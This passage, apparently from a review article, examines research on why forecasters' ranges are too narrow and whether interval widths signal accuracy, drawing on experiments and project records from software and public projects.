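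Asking the manager for confidence instead of a range would not remove this noise. Suppose the manager uses five cases to judge the probability that each project's outcome will be within 100 hours of the forecast. The answer can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. For projects with standard deviations of 100 and 300 hours, the manager would give the riskier project the higher probability about 4% of the time and rate the two equally another 9%. Judging a given margin would make the manager's probabilities correct on average, but would not rank the projects better than ranges do.

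Random error in the widths has a similar effect. If the manager randomly halves some ranges and widens the others by half, a project with a standard deviation of 200 hours will, a quarter of the time, get a wider range than one with a standard deviation of 300 hours.

Ignoring doubt about an average could do more to distort the order of ranges, but it also gives the common claim its best theoretical support. For example, two projects may each vary with a standard deviation of 200 hours. The manager knows the average for the first, but has never done anything like the second, and the estimate of its average has a standard deviation of 300 hours. A manager who ignores this doubt will give both projects an interval of plus or minus 329 hours, although the second needs plus or minus 593. The ranges then don't show the most important difference between the projects. Soll and colleagues' second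 experiment is consistent with this, because people spread their probabilities no more widely when they lacked a useful hint.

In the third experiment, however, people who rated their confidence gave lower probabilities when they felt less sure of their choice. A manager who gives two projects the same range might therefore still be able to say which average they are less sure of. Asking about confidence separately would then be worthwhile, provided that people's sense of what they don't know predicts their errors well.

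## Studies of what recipients of forecasts reward

Forecasters may give ranges they know are too narrow, because wide ones would seem useless or make them look incompetent. The theories so far assume instead that people try to state sound ranges and fail. One software developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would take very wide ranges as "a total lack of competence" and learn nothing from them, so the developer preferred narrower ranges that would miss the actual value more often. If many forecasters think this way, their low hit rates partly reflect what they expect listeners to want.

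### The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness

A forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% next year is very likely to be right, but it is little help for planning. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed that people judge estimates by balancing accuracy against informativeness. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings supported this model.

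*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes a question in which respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and respondents were told that the correct answer was 159. Of the respondents, 90% thought the narrower range was better, although only the wider one contained the answer.

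In a similar task in Yaniv and Foster's *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), respondents imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for quick estimates. For each question, they saw both estimates and the correct answer, then chose which aide to consult in future. Cevolani and Coraci report in *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation* that, on a question about federal spending on education, around 80% preferred the narrower estimate even though it was wrong. They also give two examples in which people preferred the wider range.

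| Correct answer | Narrower range (distance from midpoint to answer) | Wider range (distance from midpoint to answer) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 countries | 140–150 (14) | 50–300 (16) | Narrower |
| $22.5 billion | 18–20 (3.5) | 20–40 (7.5) | Narrower |
| 1894 | 1870–1890 (14) | 1875–1925 (6) | Wider |
| 713 | 800–850 (112) | 600–800 (13) | Wider |

In all four cases, people preferred the range whose midpoint was closer to the answer, so they may have been rewarding a more accurate best guess instead of a narrower range. But this explanation is weak for the United Nations result, because the two midpoints were almost equally far off.

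Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by dividing the error of the best guess, or of the range's midpoint if there is no best guess, by the width of the range. For the United Nations question, the midpoints of "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" miss by nearly the same amount. But the first is about 1.5 widths from the answer and the second about 14, so the second range counts as much less accurate. Their model combines this scaled error with a measure of informativeness that depends on the width.

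A simple version of such a score, in which lower is better, is |*t* − *m*| / *g* + α ln *g*. Here *t* is the correct answer, *m* is the midpoint of the range, *g* is its width, and α is a constant for how much the listener dislikes wide ranges. For the United Nations question, the narrow range scores 1.4 + 2.30α and the wide one 0.06 + 5.52α, so the narrow range has the better score if α is above about 0.42. With α at 0.6, the preferred range has the better score in all four examples, though two are nearly ties.

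The formula also shows which range a forecaster should give a listener with these tastes. The forecaster doesn't know the error yet, but the expected score is lowest when the range's width equals the expected error divided by α. For a manager whose forecast of 1,000 hours has a standard deviation of 200, the expected error is about 160 hours. With α at 0.6, the best range is about 867 to 1,133 hours, which would contain the outcome 49% of the time, close to the usual hit rate for people's 90% intervals. A 90% interval would be best if α were about 0.24, and a listener with that α would prefer the wide United Nations range.

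A forecaster who followed this rule would rank forecasts perfectly, because the widths of the intervals would be proportional to the expected errors. But the intervals would be badly calibrated, because the rule doesn't depend on the confidence level in the question. Practitioners are commonly said to show this pattern.

### Whether wider ranges went with larger errors

Yaniv and Foster (1997) tested how people produce ranges. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions under different instructions. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and chose a scale for each question from a set that ran from very coarse to very fine.

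| Instructions | Hit rate | Typical error divided by width | Correlation between width and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as if to a friend | 55% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Give a 95% interval | 43% | 1.08 | 0.76 |
| Give a best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

People who had to be 95% sure did not give significantly wider ranges than the others. The median person in that group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to reach a 95% hit rate, and even the best-calibrated person would have needed ranges five times as wide. If a manager says "900 to 1,100 hours", making the range five times as wide gives 500 to 1,500 hours, and making it 17 times as wide gives a range that starts below zero.

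Yaniv and Foster suggest treating an intuitive range as a sign of how large the error is likely to be. In the conversational group, about 80% of correct answers were within one and a half widths of the range's midpoint. If the manager's ranges were like theirs, a range of "900 to 1,100" hours would imply about an 80% chance that the true figure is between 700 and 1,300.

The correlations between width and error that Yaniv and Foster found could be high even if people had no ability to rank their answers by reliability. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Yaniv and Foster used absolute widths and errors, which both tend to be larger for larger quantities. Suppose someone gives every answer a range of plus or minus 10%, and their percentage errors are equally variable on every question. The widths then don't indicate which answers to trust. Yet if about two-thirds of the correct answers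 are within a factor of seven of the middle one, the correlation between the logarithms of width and error, which Yaniv and Foster also used, will be about 0.87.

The conversational group's choice of scales is better evidence. If the group had always used the finest scale, only 5% of their answers would have been right, compared with 67% on the second-coarsest. When they chose their own scales, they were right between 37% and 56% of the time on each scale except the coarsest, which always contained the answer. They apparently chose finer scales when they knew more. The size of the numbers can't easily explain this, because each question had its own set of scales.

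People may make this adjustment less well when they know very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people make their answers as coarse as they liked, but found that they often answered more precisely than their own standard of confidence allowed, particularly when their knowledge was poor. A "don't know" option let them avoid choosing between an uninformative answer and one they didn't trust. A planner who always insists on a range may therefore get misleadingly narrow ranges for the least familiar projects.

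### Two hypothetical developers

Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether software managers prefer narrow ranges. They recruited 37 software professionals who were taking a course in effort estimation at a Norwegian company, all with some experience of managing projects. After a short lesson on prediction intervals, the participants imagined managing two developers who had each estimated the same five tasks. The participants saw every estimate along with the actual effort.

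In one scenario, both developers gave the same most likely values and said they were 90% sure of their ranges, but one gave much wider ranges. When the most likely effort was 10, for example, one gave a range of 8 to 12 and the other 2 to 20. The narrow ranges contained the actual effort in three of the five tasks, and the wide ranges in four.

| Question | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges | No difference | Don't know |
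|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose estimates would you prefer? | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Who knew more about how to do the tasks? | 29 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Who knew more about the uncertainty? | 11 | 17 | 2 | 7 |

Almost everyone preferred the developer with narrow ranges, although more of them thought the one with wider ranges understood the uncertainty better. Both developers gave the same most likely values, so a better best guess can't explain the preference. Participants seem to have distinguished knowing how to do a task from knowing how uncertain it is, and valued the first more.

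Preferring the narrow ranges was more reasonable than it appears from the hit rates. Five tasks are little evidence, and even a developer with well-calibrated 90% intervals would have three or fewer hits about 8% of the time. The narrow ranges would also have worked well for planning the whole project, since their maximums add up to 38 and the actual effort was 32, while the maximums of the wide ranges add up to 68. But a manager planning each task separately would have had the wrong range for two of the five.

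In the other scenario, both developers gave the same five ranges, and three of them contained the actual value. One developer claimed to be 90% sure, while the other claimed 60%, which matched the hit rate.

| Question | 90% sure | 60% sure | No difference | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose estimates would you prefer? | 15 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Who knew more about how to do the tasks? | 15 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
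| Who knew more about the uncertainty? | 3 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Participants were evenly split between the two developers. Of the 15 who preferred the overconfident one, 11 thought the other knew more about the uncertainty, although the developers differed only in the uncertainty they stated. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that these participants may have assumed that the more confident developer's successful ranges came from more knowledge and better analysis.

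Together, the scenarios suggest that recipients penalize a developer much less for admitting doubt through a lower probability than through a wider range. This could produce the pattern in the common claim even if practitioners were equally good at ranking their estimates and judging how wide the ranges should be. They could safely say which estimates they trusted less, but would have a reason to keep the ranges narrow. This difference is also a reason to use interval evaluation, because the forecaster doesn't choose the width.

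### Forecasters and users who preferred 95% intervals

Other evidence suggests that recipients welcome uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that earlier research supports opposite predictions about whether adding a confidence interval to advice makes people more or less likely to follow it.

Önkal and Bolger (2004), in *Provider–user differences in perceived usefulness of forecasting formats*, asked 102 business students in Turkey to act as both providers and users of forecasts. As providers, the students forecast 16 series that the researchers described as stock prices. They gave each forecast as a single value, as a probability that the price would rise or fall, as a 50% interval and as a 95% interval. As users, they received forecasts for 16 other series in the same four formats and chose four stocks to invest in. In each role, they rated each format's usefulness from 1 to 7, before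 and after learning how well they had done.

| Format | Provider, before feedback | Provider, after feedback | User, before feedback | User, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.33 |
| Probability of a rise or fall | 4.98 | 4.69 | 5.21 | 5.06 |
| 50% interval | 4.78 | 4.71 | 4.93 | 4.82 |
| Single value | 4.68 | 4.45 | 4.74 | 4.68 |

The students rated 95% intervals highest in both roles and single values lowest or nearly lowest. When the students were users, some received intervals half as wide as the researchers had calculated, and others received intervals one and a half times as wide. Despite this threefold difference in width, the two groups rated 95% intervals almost equally, at 5.47 and 5.50 before feedback.

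The students' own 95% intervals contained the price only 73% of the time, and their 50% intervals 51% of the time. They considered 95% intervals the most useful format and still made them too narrow, so a belief that wide intervals are useless can't fully explain the narrowness.

### What may explain the conflicting preferences

The software professionals compared ranges of different widths with the same stated probability. If two developers are both 90% sure and one gives a much wider range, that developer either knows less about the task or is more honest about the uncertainty. The students compared intervals with different probabilities. A single forecaster can give both a narrow 50% interval and a wide 95% one from the same beliefs, so the wider interval isn't a sign that the forecaster knows less.

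Two experiments in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) support this explanation. In one, 250 people read about two geologists who predicted how far lava would flow. One gave a range of 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km, and neither stated a probability. Most participants (88%) thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. In the other experiment, 248 people read predictions about a flood. One geologist gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km and the other a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Most participants (87%) thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain.

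Each student also saw only one width of 95% interval, so they had little basis for calling it too wide, much like the students who gave ranges at a single confidence level. Önkal and Bolger's participants gave another reason, saying they could use the other formats to make up for an interval that was too wide or too narrow. The students were also rating formats while taking a forecasting course, whereas the software professionals were choosing between people.

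The 50% intervals may have had a particular disadvantage. Önkal and Bolger cite work by Yates and colleagues in which people saw a forecast of 50% as a sign of incompetence, ignorance or laziness. Önkal and Bolger suggest that 75% intervals might have done better than 95% ones.

Recipients may also reward different things once they know the outcome. In the flood experiment, the water always reached a distance outside the narrow range but inside the wide one. Participants rated each prediction's correctness from 1 to 7, giving the wide range an average of 6.1 and the narrow one 3.2, even though a well-calibrated 50% interval misses half the time.

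People in Yaniv and Foster's experiments knew the correct answer, but many still preferred a narrow range that did not contain it. They were judging which estimate was better or which aide to consult, not which prediction was correct. In practice, forecasters get credit for being informative as soon as they give a forecast, while credit for accuracy comes later. Yaniv and Foster suggest this delay encourages narrow ranges.

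### Whether recipients make better decisions

People may like a format without making better use of it. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked participants how much of each product to make for the following week. Each unit of shortfall cost either twice or half as much as each unit of surplus. Participants received a single-number forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals did not improve their decisions, and people who received them responded less appropriately to the difference in costs.

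A planner needs more than an interval to decide how much to make. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 200, and a shortage costs twice as much per unit as a surplus. The planner should make enough to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand, which is about 1,086 units. That is 22% of the way from the middle of the 95% interval to its upper limit, but 64% of the way for the 50% interval. Few people could find these points by intuition. Goodwin and colleagues proposed a simple rule for using intervals and found that applying it to 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions.

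Scenarios describing possible futures don't necessarily help either. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found that people who received scenarios as well as past demand made production decisions further from the best ones than people who received only past demand. A recipient who ignores a sound range may therefore benefit more from a rule for using it than from a better range.

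### Whether narrow ranges are reasonable

In *Good Guesses*, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) defend the preference for informative answers, arguing that people who are unsure of an answer aim for the best trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Suppose a manager thinks a project has a 45% chance of finishing in March, 35% in April and 20% in May. Although "March" is probably wrong, it is a sensible guess, unlike "March, April or May", which is certain to be right but useless.

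On this view, a person who gives a narrow range is making a good guess instead of misjudging the probabilities. This would explain why people give much the same range for different confidence levels, and why they doubt their own 90% intervals when asked how many are right. It would also explain why people do better when they state each limit separately. "700 to 1,300 hours" is more specific than "500 to 1,500". But if a manager has to name one figure that the project is 95% sure to exceed, 700 is no more specific than 500, so the manager has no reason to raise the figure.

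Cevolani and Coraci defend narrow ranges differently, by measuring how close a range is to the truth as the average distance of its values from the correct answer. By this measure, a narrow range that just misses the answer can score better than a wide one that contains it. In their simulations, however, the best answer was a single value, so the theory doesn't explain why people give ranges as wide as they do. They also equate a range's probability with the share of possible values it covers. In their bell-curve example, which has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1, they label the range from 21 to 40 a 20% interval because it covers 20 of the 100 possible values, even though it is almost certain to contain the answer.

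One objection to these defences is that the question asks for 90%. A forecaster who gives a 90% interval has stated a probability, unlike someone who tells a friend "about an hour". Yaniv and Foster told their 95% group that only 5% of their answers could be wrong. A defender could reply that people are following a conversational habit that usually works well, and that most experiments give them little reason to change it. That may excuse the forecaster, but a company that sets its reserve from the supposed 90% interval will still run out of money too often.

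Companies could use a scoring rule to discourage forecasters from giving ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a forecaster loses one point for every hour of the range's width and, if the outcome falls outside the range, 20 points for every hour by which it misses. Lowering the bottom limit by an hour loses one point but avoids losing about 20 if the outcome is below the range, so it is worth doing when the chance of that is above 5%. The same reasoning applies to the top limit, so the forecaster's best answer is a 90% interval. If people who understood this rule and cared about the points still gave narrow ranges, a wish to seem informative would be an unlikely explanation.

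### Overprecision without asking for a range

Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, avoided the problem by asking for single estimates instead of ranges. They inferred how precise people thought their knowledge was from how far people shifted their estimates to avoid the more heavily penalized kind of error.

Suppose a trip takes 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10, and each minute late is nine times as bad as a minute early. The traveller should allow about 53 minutes, which gives a 90% chance of being on time. A traveller who thinks the standard deviation is only 5 will allow about 46 minutes and be late 26% of the time. An observer who knows how much worse lateness is and how much actual trip times vary can tell from the 46 minutes that the traveller was too sure.

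Mannes and Moore ran three studies in which people estimated the local high temperature on randomly chosen days. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, participants earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Some trials rewarded close estimates on either side, others only correct guesses or overestimates, and others only correct guesses or underestimates. Participants shifted their estimates in the right direction after feedback, but by less than their actual knowledge of the temperatures justified. Only exaggerated feedback, which made their errors look 2.5 times as large, counteracted this.

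These participants had no range to narrow, and the lottery tickets rewarded them for allowing for their errors, so wanting to seem informative probably does not explain the result. They might have stayed too close to their first estimates for another reason, such as a general reluctance to revise numbers. But Mannes and Moore found that people who were more confident in their estimates adjusted them less, which suggests that overconfidence was at least part of the cause.

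## Records of software and public projects

Ellis-Braithwaite and colleagues justified their confidence scale by saying that practitioners can tell which of their predictions are more uncertain but have trouble quantifying the interval. They relied on a single experiment, which tested something else. Researchers can use project records to test both parts of the claim if the records show what people predicted, how sure they were and what happened.

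### The experiment behind the claim

Andrea Herrmann, a software engineering researcher, ran an experiment at a conference in Essen in March 2011. Berenbach, Daneva and colleagues (2011) published it in the conference proceedings, *17th International working conference on Requirements Engineering*. The 50 participants, who had worked in computing for 15 years on average, estimated the likelihood of and damage from various mishaps, such as a new laptop crashing within a year or a typing error spoiling a Google search. One group read vague descriptions of the mishaps and the other read more specific ones.

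Everyone gave each estimate in several units. They stated probability as a percentage of uses, as times per year and on a scale of 1 to 7, and damage in euros, in hours lost and on two more seven-point scales. They then rated how certain they felt about their estimates in each unit, from −2 to +2, and wrote down how uncertain those estimates might be.

Herrmann measured the actual uncertainty by how much participants disagreed. The table shows the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their average. The first figure in each cell is for the vague descriptions and the second for the specific ones.

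| Unit | Average certainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, 1–7 points | 0.24 / 0.95 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| Probability, % of uses | −0.16 / 0.23 | 1.66 / 1.57 |
| Times per year | −0.20 / 0.32 | 2.01 / 2.36 |
| Dissatisfaction, 1–7 points | 1.08 / 1.32 | 0.43 / 0.46 |
| Damage, 1–7 points | 0.38 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.51 |
| Hours lost | 0.04 / 0.09 | 3.10 / 1.87 |
| Damage in euros | −0.79 / −0.57 | 3.13 / 1.81 |

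Participants felt most certain about the point scales, where they also disagreed least. Herrmann concluded that they could judge which of their estimates were more certain "in terms of metrics", meaning units. Ellis-Braithwaite and colleagues took a much broader finding from this by leaving out the qualification, although Herrmann's closing sentence leaves it out too. Someone who knows that euros are harder to estimate than points may still not know whether the laptop estimate is better than the Google one.

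Even the finding about units is mostly due to arithmetic. If participants had picked their points uniformly at random from 1 to 7, the coefficient of variation would have been about 0.5. Answers between 1 and 7 cannot produce a value above about 1.13, which is lower than any of the figures for the other four units, so the point scales were certain to show less disagreement, whatever the participants knew.

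Disagreement between participants is also a poor measure of their error, because they answered for themselves. Their use of Google ranged from 200 to 15,000 searches a year, so two people could give very different answers and both be right. Herrmann had published crash rates for laptops (7.2% in the first year and 31% within three), but used them only to check whether the average estimates were realistic. The experiment did not test whether people who felt more certain were closer to the truth.

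The evidence for the second half of the claim is no better. Participants who read the vague descriptions put the uncertainty in their estimates at 1,785 euros, but the standard deviation across the group was 17,338. Those who read the specific descriptions put it at 11,793 euros, and the standard deviation was 4,722. The mismatches are large, but a person's uncertainty about their own loss need not equal the spread of losses across a group. Nobody gave a range with a stated probability, so a hit rate can't be calculated.

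For the point scales, participants expected an uncertainty of 1.5 to 2.6 points. Herrmann lists standard deviations of about half a point, which would mean participants were too pessimistic, but elsewhere describes the estimates as varying by plus or minus two points. If the second description is right, participants estimated the uncertainty quite well.

### Three usable projects out of more than 100

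Jørgensen and colleagues examined more than 100 projects at six software organisations, looking for ones in which they could compare ranges with outcomes. About 30% of the projects had minimum and maximum figures for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual hours under the same headings as the estimates. Even for those three, the researchers had to split and combine some entries.

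Most of these developers therefore had no way to find out how often their ranges were right. Other studies found no overconfidence in weather forecasters, expert bridge players and horse-race bettors. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that these groups make many similar predictions and soon learn the results. A software developer may learn the result months later, if at all, and can then blame a miss on changes to what the client wanted.

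The researchers added 13 student projects to the three industrial ones. Each took three to five computer science students about three months. The students gave 90% intervals. The professionals gave minimum and maximum figures that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside, with no set confidence level.

| | Industrial projects | Student projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 3 | 13 |
| Activities | 49 | 195 |
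| Hit rate | 33%, 44% and 21% | 62% on average (40% to 100%) |
| Average relative width | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Correlation between width and error | 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.5 |

The industrial hit rates correspond to 16 hits out of 49, which is far too low for any sensible reading of "very unlikely", even without a stated confidence level. A general tendency to underestimate doesn't explain the low hit rate, because the projects' total estimates were off by only 15%, 6% and 13%, and their activities were slightly more likely to finish below the minimum than above the maximum. Errors on separate activities largely cancelled out in the totals, so a manager who looked only at the totals would have had little reason to distrust the ranges.

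The students may have done better because they knew how little they knew and nobody expected narrow ranges from them. Jørgensen and colleagues also mention that the course had taught the students about overconfidence, whereas the professional managers interviewed were barely aware of the problem.

#### What the widths showed

None of the correlations between relative width and error was significant, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the widths were not a meaningful guide to accuracy. But each correlation is based on a small number of activities. In a project with 15 activities, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

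Another comparison in the same data is slightly more favourable to the developers. If they had chosen widths without regard to risk, wider ranges should have contained the outcome more often. Instead, the median width was about the same for ranges that contained the outcome and ranges that missed it, at 0.51 and 0.54 in the industrial projects and 1.05 and 1.14 in the student ones. This could happen if people gave riskier activities wider ranges but made all the ranges too narrow. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this explanation, which matches the common claim about practitioners, but the weak correlations count against it.

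If the explanation is right, multiplying the widths of all the ranges by a constant would correct them, but the constant might have to be very large. In one industrial project, the ranges had an average relative width of 0.35 and would have needed one of about 3.0 to contain 90% of the outcomes. For an activity estimated at 40 hours, a range of 33 to 47 hours would become roughly 5 to 125 hours. The researchers doubt that the people on the project would have accepted such wide ranges.

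Jørgensen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jørgensen and Sjøberg in which experienced software maintainers judged the risk of major unexpected problems in their tasks. A simple model that used only whether a task was small or large predicted those problems better than the maintainers did. The study tested ranking without asking for ranges, so difficulty with stating ranges can't explain the maintainers' poor result.

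### Twenty ranges for one project

In a second study, Jørgensen and colleagues paid a large e-commerce software company to let 20 of its professionals estimate a project it had already finished. The participants didn't know the project and worked from the customer's original specification. They formed five teams, each with a manager responsible for the customer relationship, a project manager, a user interface designer and a software developer. Each person estimated the total effort alone and gave a 90% range, and then the team agreed on a joint estimate.

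The project had taken about 2,400 hours, nearly twice the company's original estimate of 1,240. Every individual estimate was too low, with the lowest at 220 hours and the highest at 2,286. Only two of the 20 individual ranges contained 2,400, and both came from customer managers.

A hit rate of 10% from one project could be misleading, because one unlucky project would make all 20 people look overconfident. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the same project could have turned out differently, though its leader recalled no exceptional problems. But some of the ranges didn't overlap. One project manager gave 268 to 332 hours and another gave 1,400 to 2,200. No outcome could have fallen inside more than 11 of the 20 ranges (55%), so bad luck can't account for most of the shortfall.

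The widths of the ranges did not help identify the better estimates, as the correlation between width and error was only 0.05. Project managers gave the narrowest ranges, with an average relative width of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the customer managers. None of the project managers' or developers' ranges contained the outcome, although they knew the most about how to do the work.

Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that technical knowledge led people to break the project into detailed tasks and add them up. This method misses any task nobody thinks of, whereas comparing the whole project with similar past ones includes such tasks automatically. That would also explain why the industrial projects in the first study had little bias. Their ranges covered activities already on the list, so forgotten ones couldn't affect them.

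#### What discussion and simple rules added

Two of the five team ranges contained 2,400 hours. The teams' ranges were no wider than the individuals', with an average relative width of 0.5, but their estimates were higher, averaging 1,548 hours instead of 1,088. If each team had simply averaged its four members' limits, none of the five ranges would have reached 2,400 hours. This fits the advice in *Evidence-based guidelines for assessment of software development cost uncertainty* (Jørgensen, 2005) to combine people's assessments through group work instead of mechanically.

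One of the successful teams estimated 2,251 hours and set a range of about 50% either way, from 1,126 to 3,377. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory recommended halving the estimate for the low end of the range and doubling it for the high end at the end of the requirements phase, then using smaller factors as the project progressed. If all 20 professionals had halved and doubled their estimates, eight ranges would have contained the outcome instead of two, though one of the eight would only just have reached it. But a fixed rule gives every project the same relative width, so the ranges don't show which estimates are less reliable.

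### Seventy projects and two ways of asking

The largest software record comes from a field trial by Jørgensen at two Norwegian companies. Over about 18 months, he collected data on 70 projects with estimates of more than ten work-hours and durations of less than about eight months. A senior manager at each company randomly assigned each project one of two questions about uncertainty. For 47 projects, estimators gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the actual effort. For the other 23, they gave the probability that the project would take more than half the estimated effort and the probability that it would take less than double.

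| | 90% range | Probability of fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 47 | 23 |
| Average stated probability | 90% | 88% |
| Hit rate | 74% | 87% |
| Average relative error of the estimates | 22% | 36% |
| Correlation with error | 0.26 (width) | −0.26 (stated probability) |

The ranges did much better than those in the three industrial projects, but were still too narrow. A hit rate of 74% means 12 misses in 47, and well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss that often only about 0.2% of the time. The people who judged fixed limits seem to have been well calibrated, even though their estimates were less accurate. Jørgensen found no differences in the tasks, the estimators' skills or the type of contract that could explain the advantage.

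The estimators were not overconfident, but whether their 88% confidence really matched the 87% hit rate depends on how Jørgensen counted hits. The 88% is an average over two separate questions, one about each limit. If people give each limit an 88% chance of holding, they imply only a 76% chance that both will hold, because there is a 12% chance of falling below one and a 12% chance of exceeding the other. Jørgensen defines a hit as an outcome inside both limits. If he used that definition here, 20 of the 23 projects were hits, and people were underconfident by about 11 percentage points. If he counted the 46 answers separately, 40 were correct, and confidence matched accuracy almost exactly.

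Jørgensen warns that the advantage may shrink or disappear with narrower limits. One reason to expect this is that the developers Gruschke and Jørgensen studied were badly overconfident about landing within 10% of their estimates. A practitioner may know that projects rarely take twice as long as planned without knowing how often they take 20% longer.

#### Whether the ranking was better than chance

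The two correlations have opposite signs because wider ranges and lower probabilities both express less confidence, and both went with larger errors. Changing the form of the question improved the overall level of people's confidence, but their confidence was just as weak a guide to which predictions were more accurate.

Jørgensen reports no significance test for either correlation. If width were unrelated to error, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.26 would occur about 8% of the time with 47 projects and about 23% of the time with 23, so neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. Gruschke and Jørgensen describe the −0.26 as coming from a field study of 70 projects. It would be significant with 70 projects, at about 3%, but only 23 of them used the question that produced it.

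Combining the two groups is more defensible, since both tested whether people could rank their estimates. The combined result is also about 3%, so these estimators probably had some ability to rank, but how much is unclear. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.51 for the larger group and, with the sign reversed, from −0.17 to 0.61 for the smaller one.

Jørgensen's error measure may also have affected the correlations. He divided the difference between estimated and actual effort by the actual effort, so a project that took five times its estimate has an error of 0.8, while one that took a fifth of its estimate has an error of 4. If people had low confidence in their estimates for projects that later overran badly, this measure would understate their skill.

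### How much there was to rank

Jørgensen attributed the near-zero correlations in his experiment with 30 software improvements to the tasks, so he expected better ranking on the 70 real projects, where estimators knew more about the work. The ranking was better, but the correlations were still weak.

In the earlier example, even a forecaster who knew which tasks were steady and which were volatile achieved a correlation of only about 0.5. The table extends that example to groups of projects with smaller and larger differences in risk, and shows roughly how many projects a researcher would need for an 80% chance of a significant result.

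| Standard deviations of the two halves | Perfect judge's correlation | Projects needed |
|---|---|---|
| 180 and 220 hours | 0.13 | 460 |
| 150 and 250 hours | 0.31 | 80 |
| 100 and 300 hours | 0.51 | 30 |
| 50 and 350 hours | 0.62 | 20 |

If the 30 software improvements were as similar as the projects in the top row, the experiment could not have distinguished a perfect judge from someone guessing.

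A perfect judge would get a correlation of about 0.26 if half the projects had a standard deviation of 160 hours and the other half 240. A mediocre judge could get the same correlation if the projects' standard deviations differed much more. The field trial has no independent measure of how much the projects differed in risk, such as past errors on each type of project, so researchers can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

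The near-zero correlations therefore don't prove that practitioners can't rank forecasts, but they also give a planner no reason to rely on the ranking. If a company's projects are too similar to rank, adding confidence scores won't help it decide which estimates to trust.

### Why calibration isn't enough

Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, argues that evaluators should measure informativeness as well as calibration. In his example, a company knows that 90% of projects of a certain type have taken less than 1,000 hours, so it could use 1,000 hours as the 90% upper limit for every new project of that type. Like the uniform intervals described earlier, this limit would be well calibrated but would not help distinguish one project from another.

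Jørgensen extends a principle from statistical forecasting, that forecasts should be as narrow as possible while staying calibrated. He adds that they should also separate high-uncertainty cases from low-uncertainty ones. His earlier work had already shown that calibration alone can mislead, because several formal models removed the overconfidence of expert judgment only by giving much wider ranges.

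To illustrate the principle, Jørgensen reanalysed the answers of 28 professionals from the experiment with 30 software improvements. Some of them had judged fixed ranges, and he converted their answers into 90% intervals by fitting a log-normal distribution, which is skewed and has no values below zero. He also gave everyone a combined score for calibration and narrowness, where lower is better.

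| | Gave 90% ranges | Judged fixed ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average relative width of 90% intervals | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Correlation between width and error | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Average error of the point estimates | 4.96 | 4.85 |
| Combined score | 4.28 | 3.92 |

People who judged fixed ranges were again better calibrated, but their intervals were about 23% wider. They were just as bad at telling which estimates were less certain. Hit rates alone would not have shown either weakness.

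The combined score is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole distribution lies from the outcome. It equals the absolute error when a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, so the scores can be compared with the errors of the point estimates. The scores are 14% lower than those errors for the first group and 19% lower for the second. Allowing for uncertainty was better than treating the estimates as certain, even though the widths didn't rank the tasks. A sensible range of the same relative width for every task might have achieved a similar gain.

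Individuals often did well on one measure and poorly on another. One professional's 90% ranges were narrow, with an average relative width of 0.20, and contained the outcome only 10% of the time. But this person's point estimates were good, so the combined score of 3.90 was better than either group's average. Jørgensen suggests that another participant, who would have ranked near the middle on calibration alone, may have been the best estimator overall.

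That participant's correlation of 0.30 between width and error may be due to chance. Across all 28 people, the correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If none of them had any ability to rank their predictions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.19 on 30 tasks. A company that picked its best rankers from these results would probably be rewarding luck, and would need to test them again on new tasks.

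### Large public projects

*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (Jørgensen, Welde and Halkjelsvik, 2021) analysed 69 large Norwegian government projects. The median estimates were quite accurate and unbiased, and the ranges around them were reasonably well calibrated. This suggests that large public projects need not have worse ranges than small software tasks, even though they take years and depend on more people.

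The estimators got the overall level of uncertainty about right, but their ranges did not show which projects had more uncertain costs. This is the opposite of what the common claim predicts. A ministry with sound 90% ranges for 69 projects could expect three or four to exceed their upper limits and set aside money for that, but it could not have used these ranges to decide which projects to watch.

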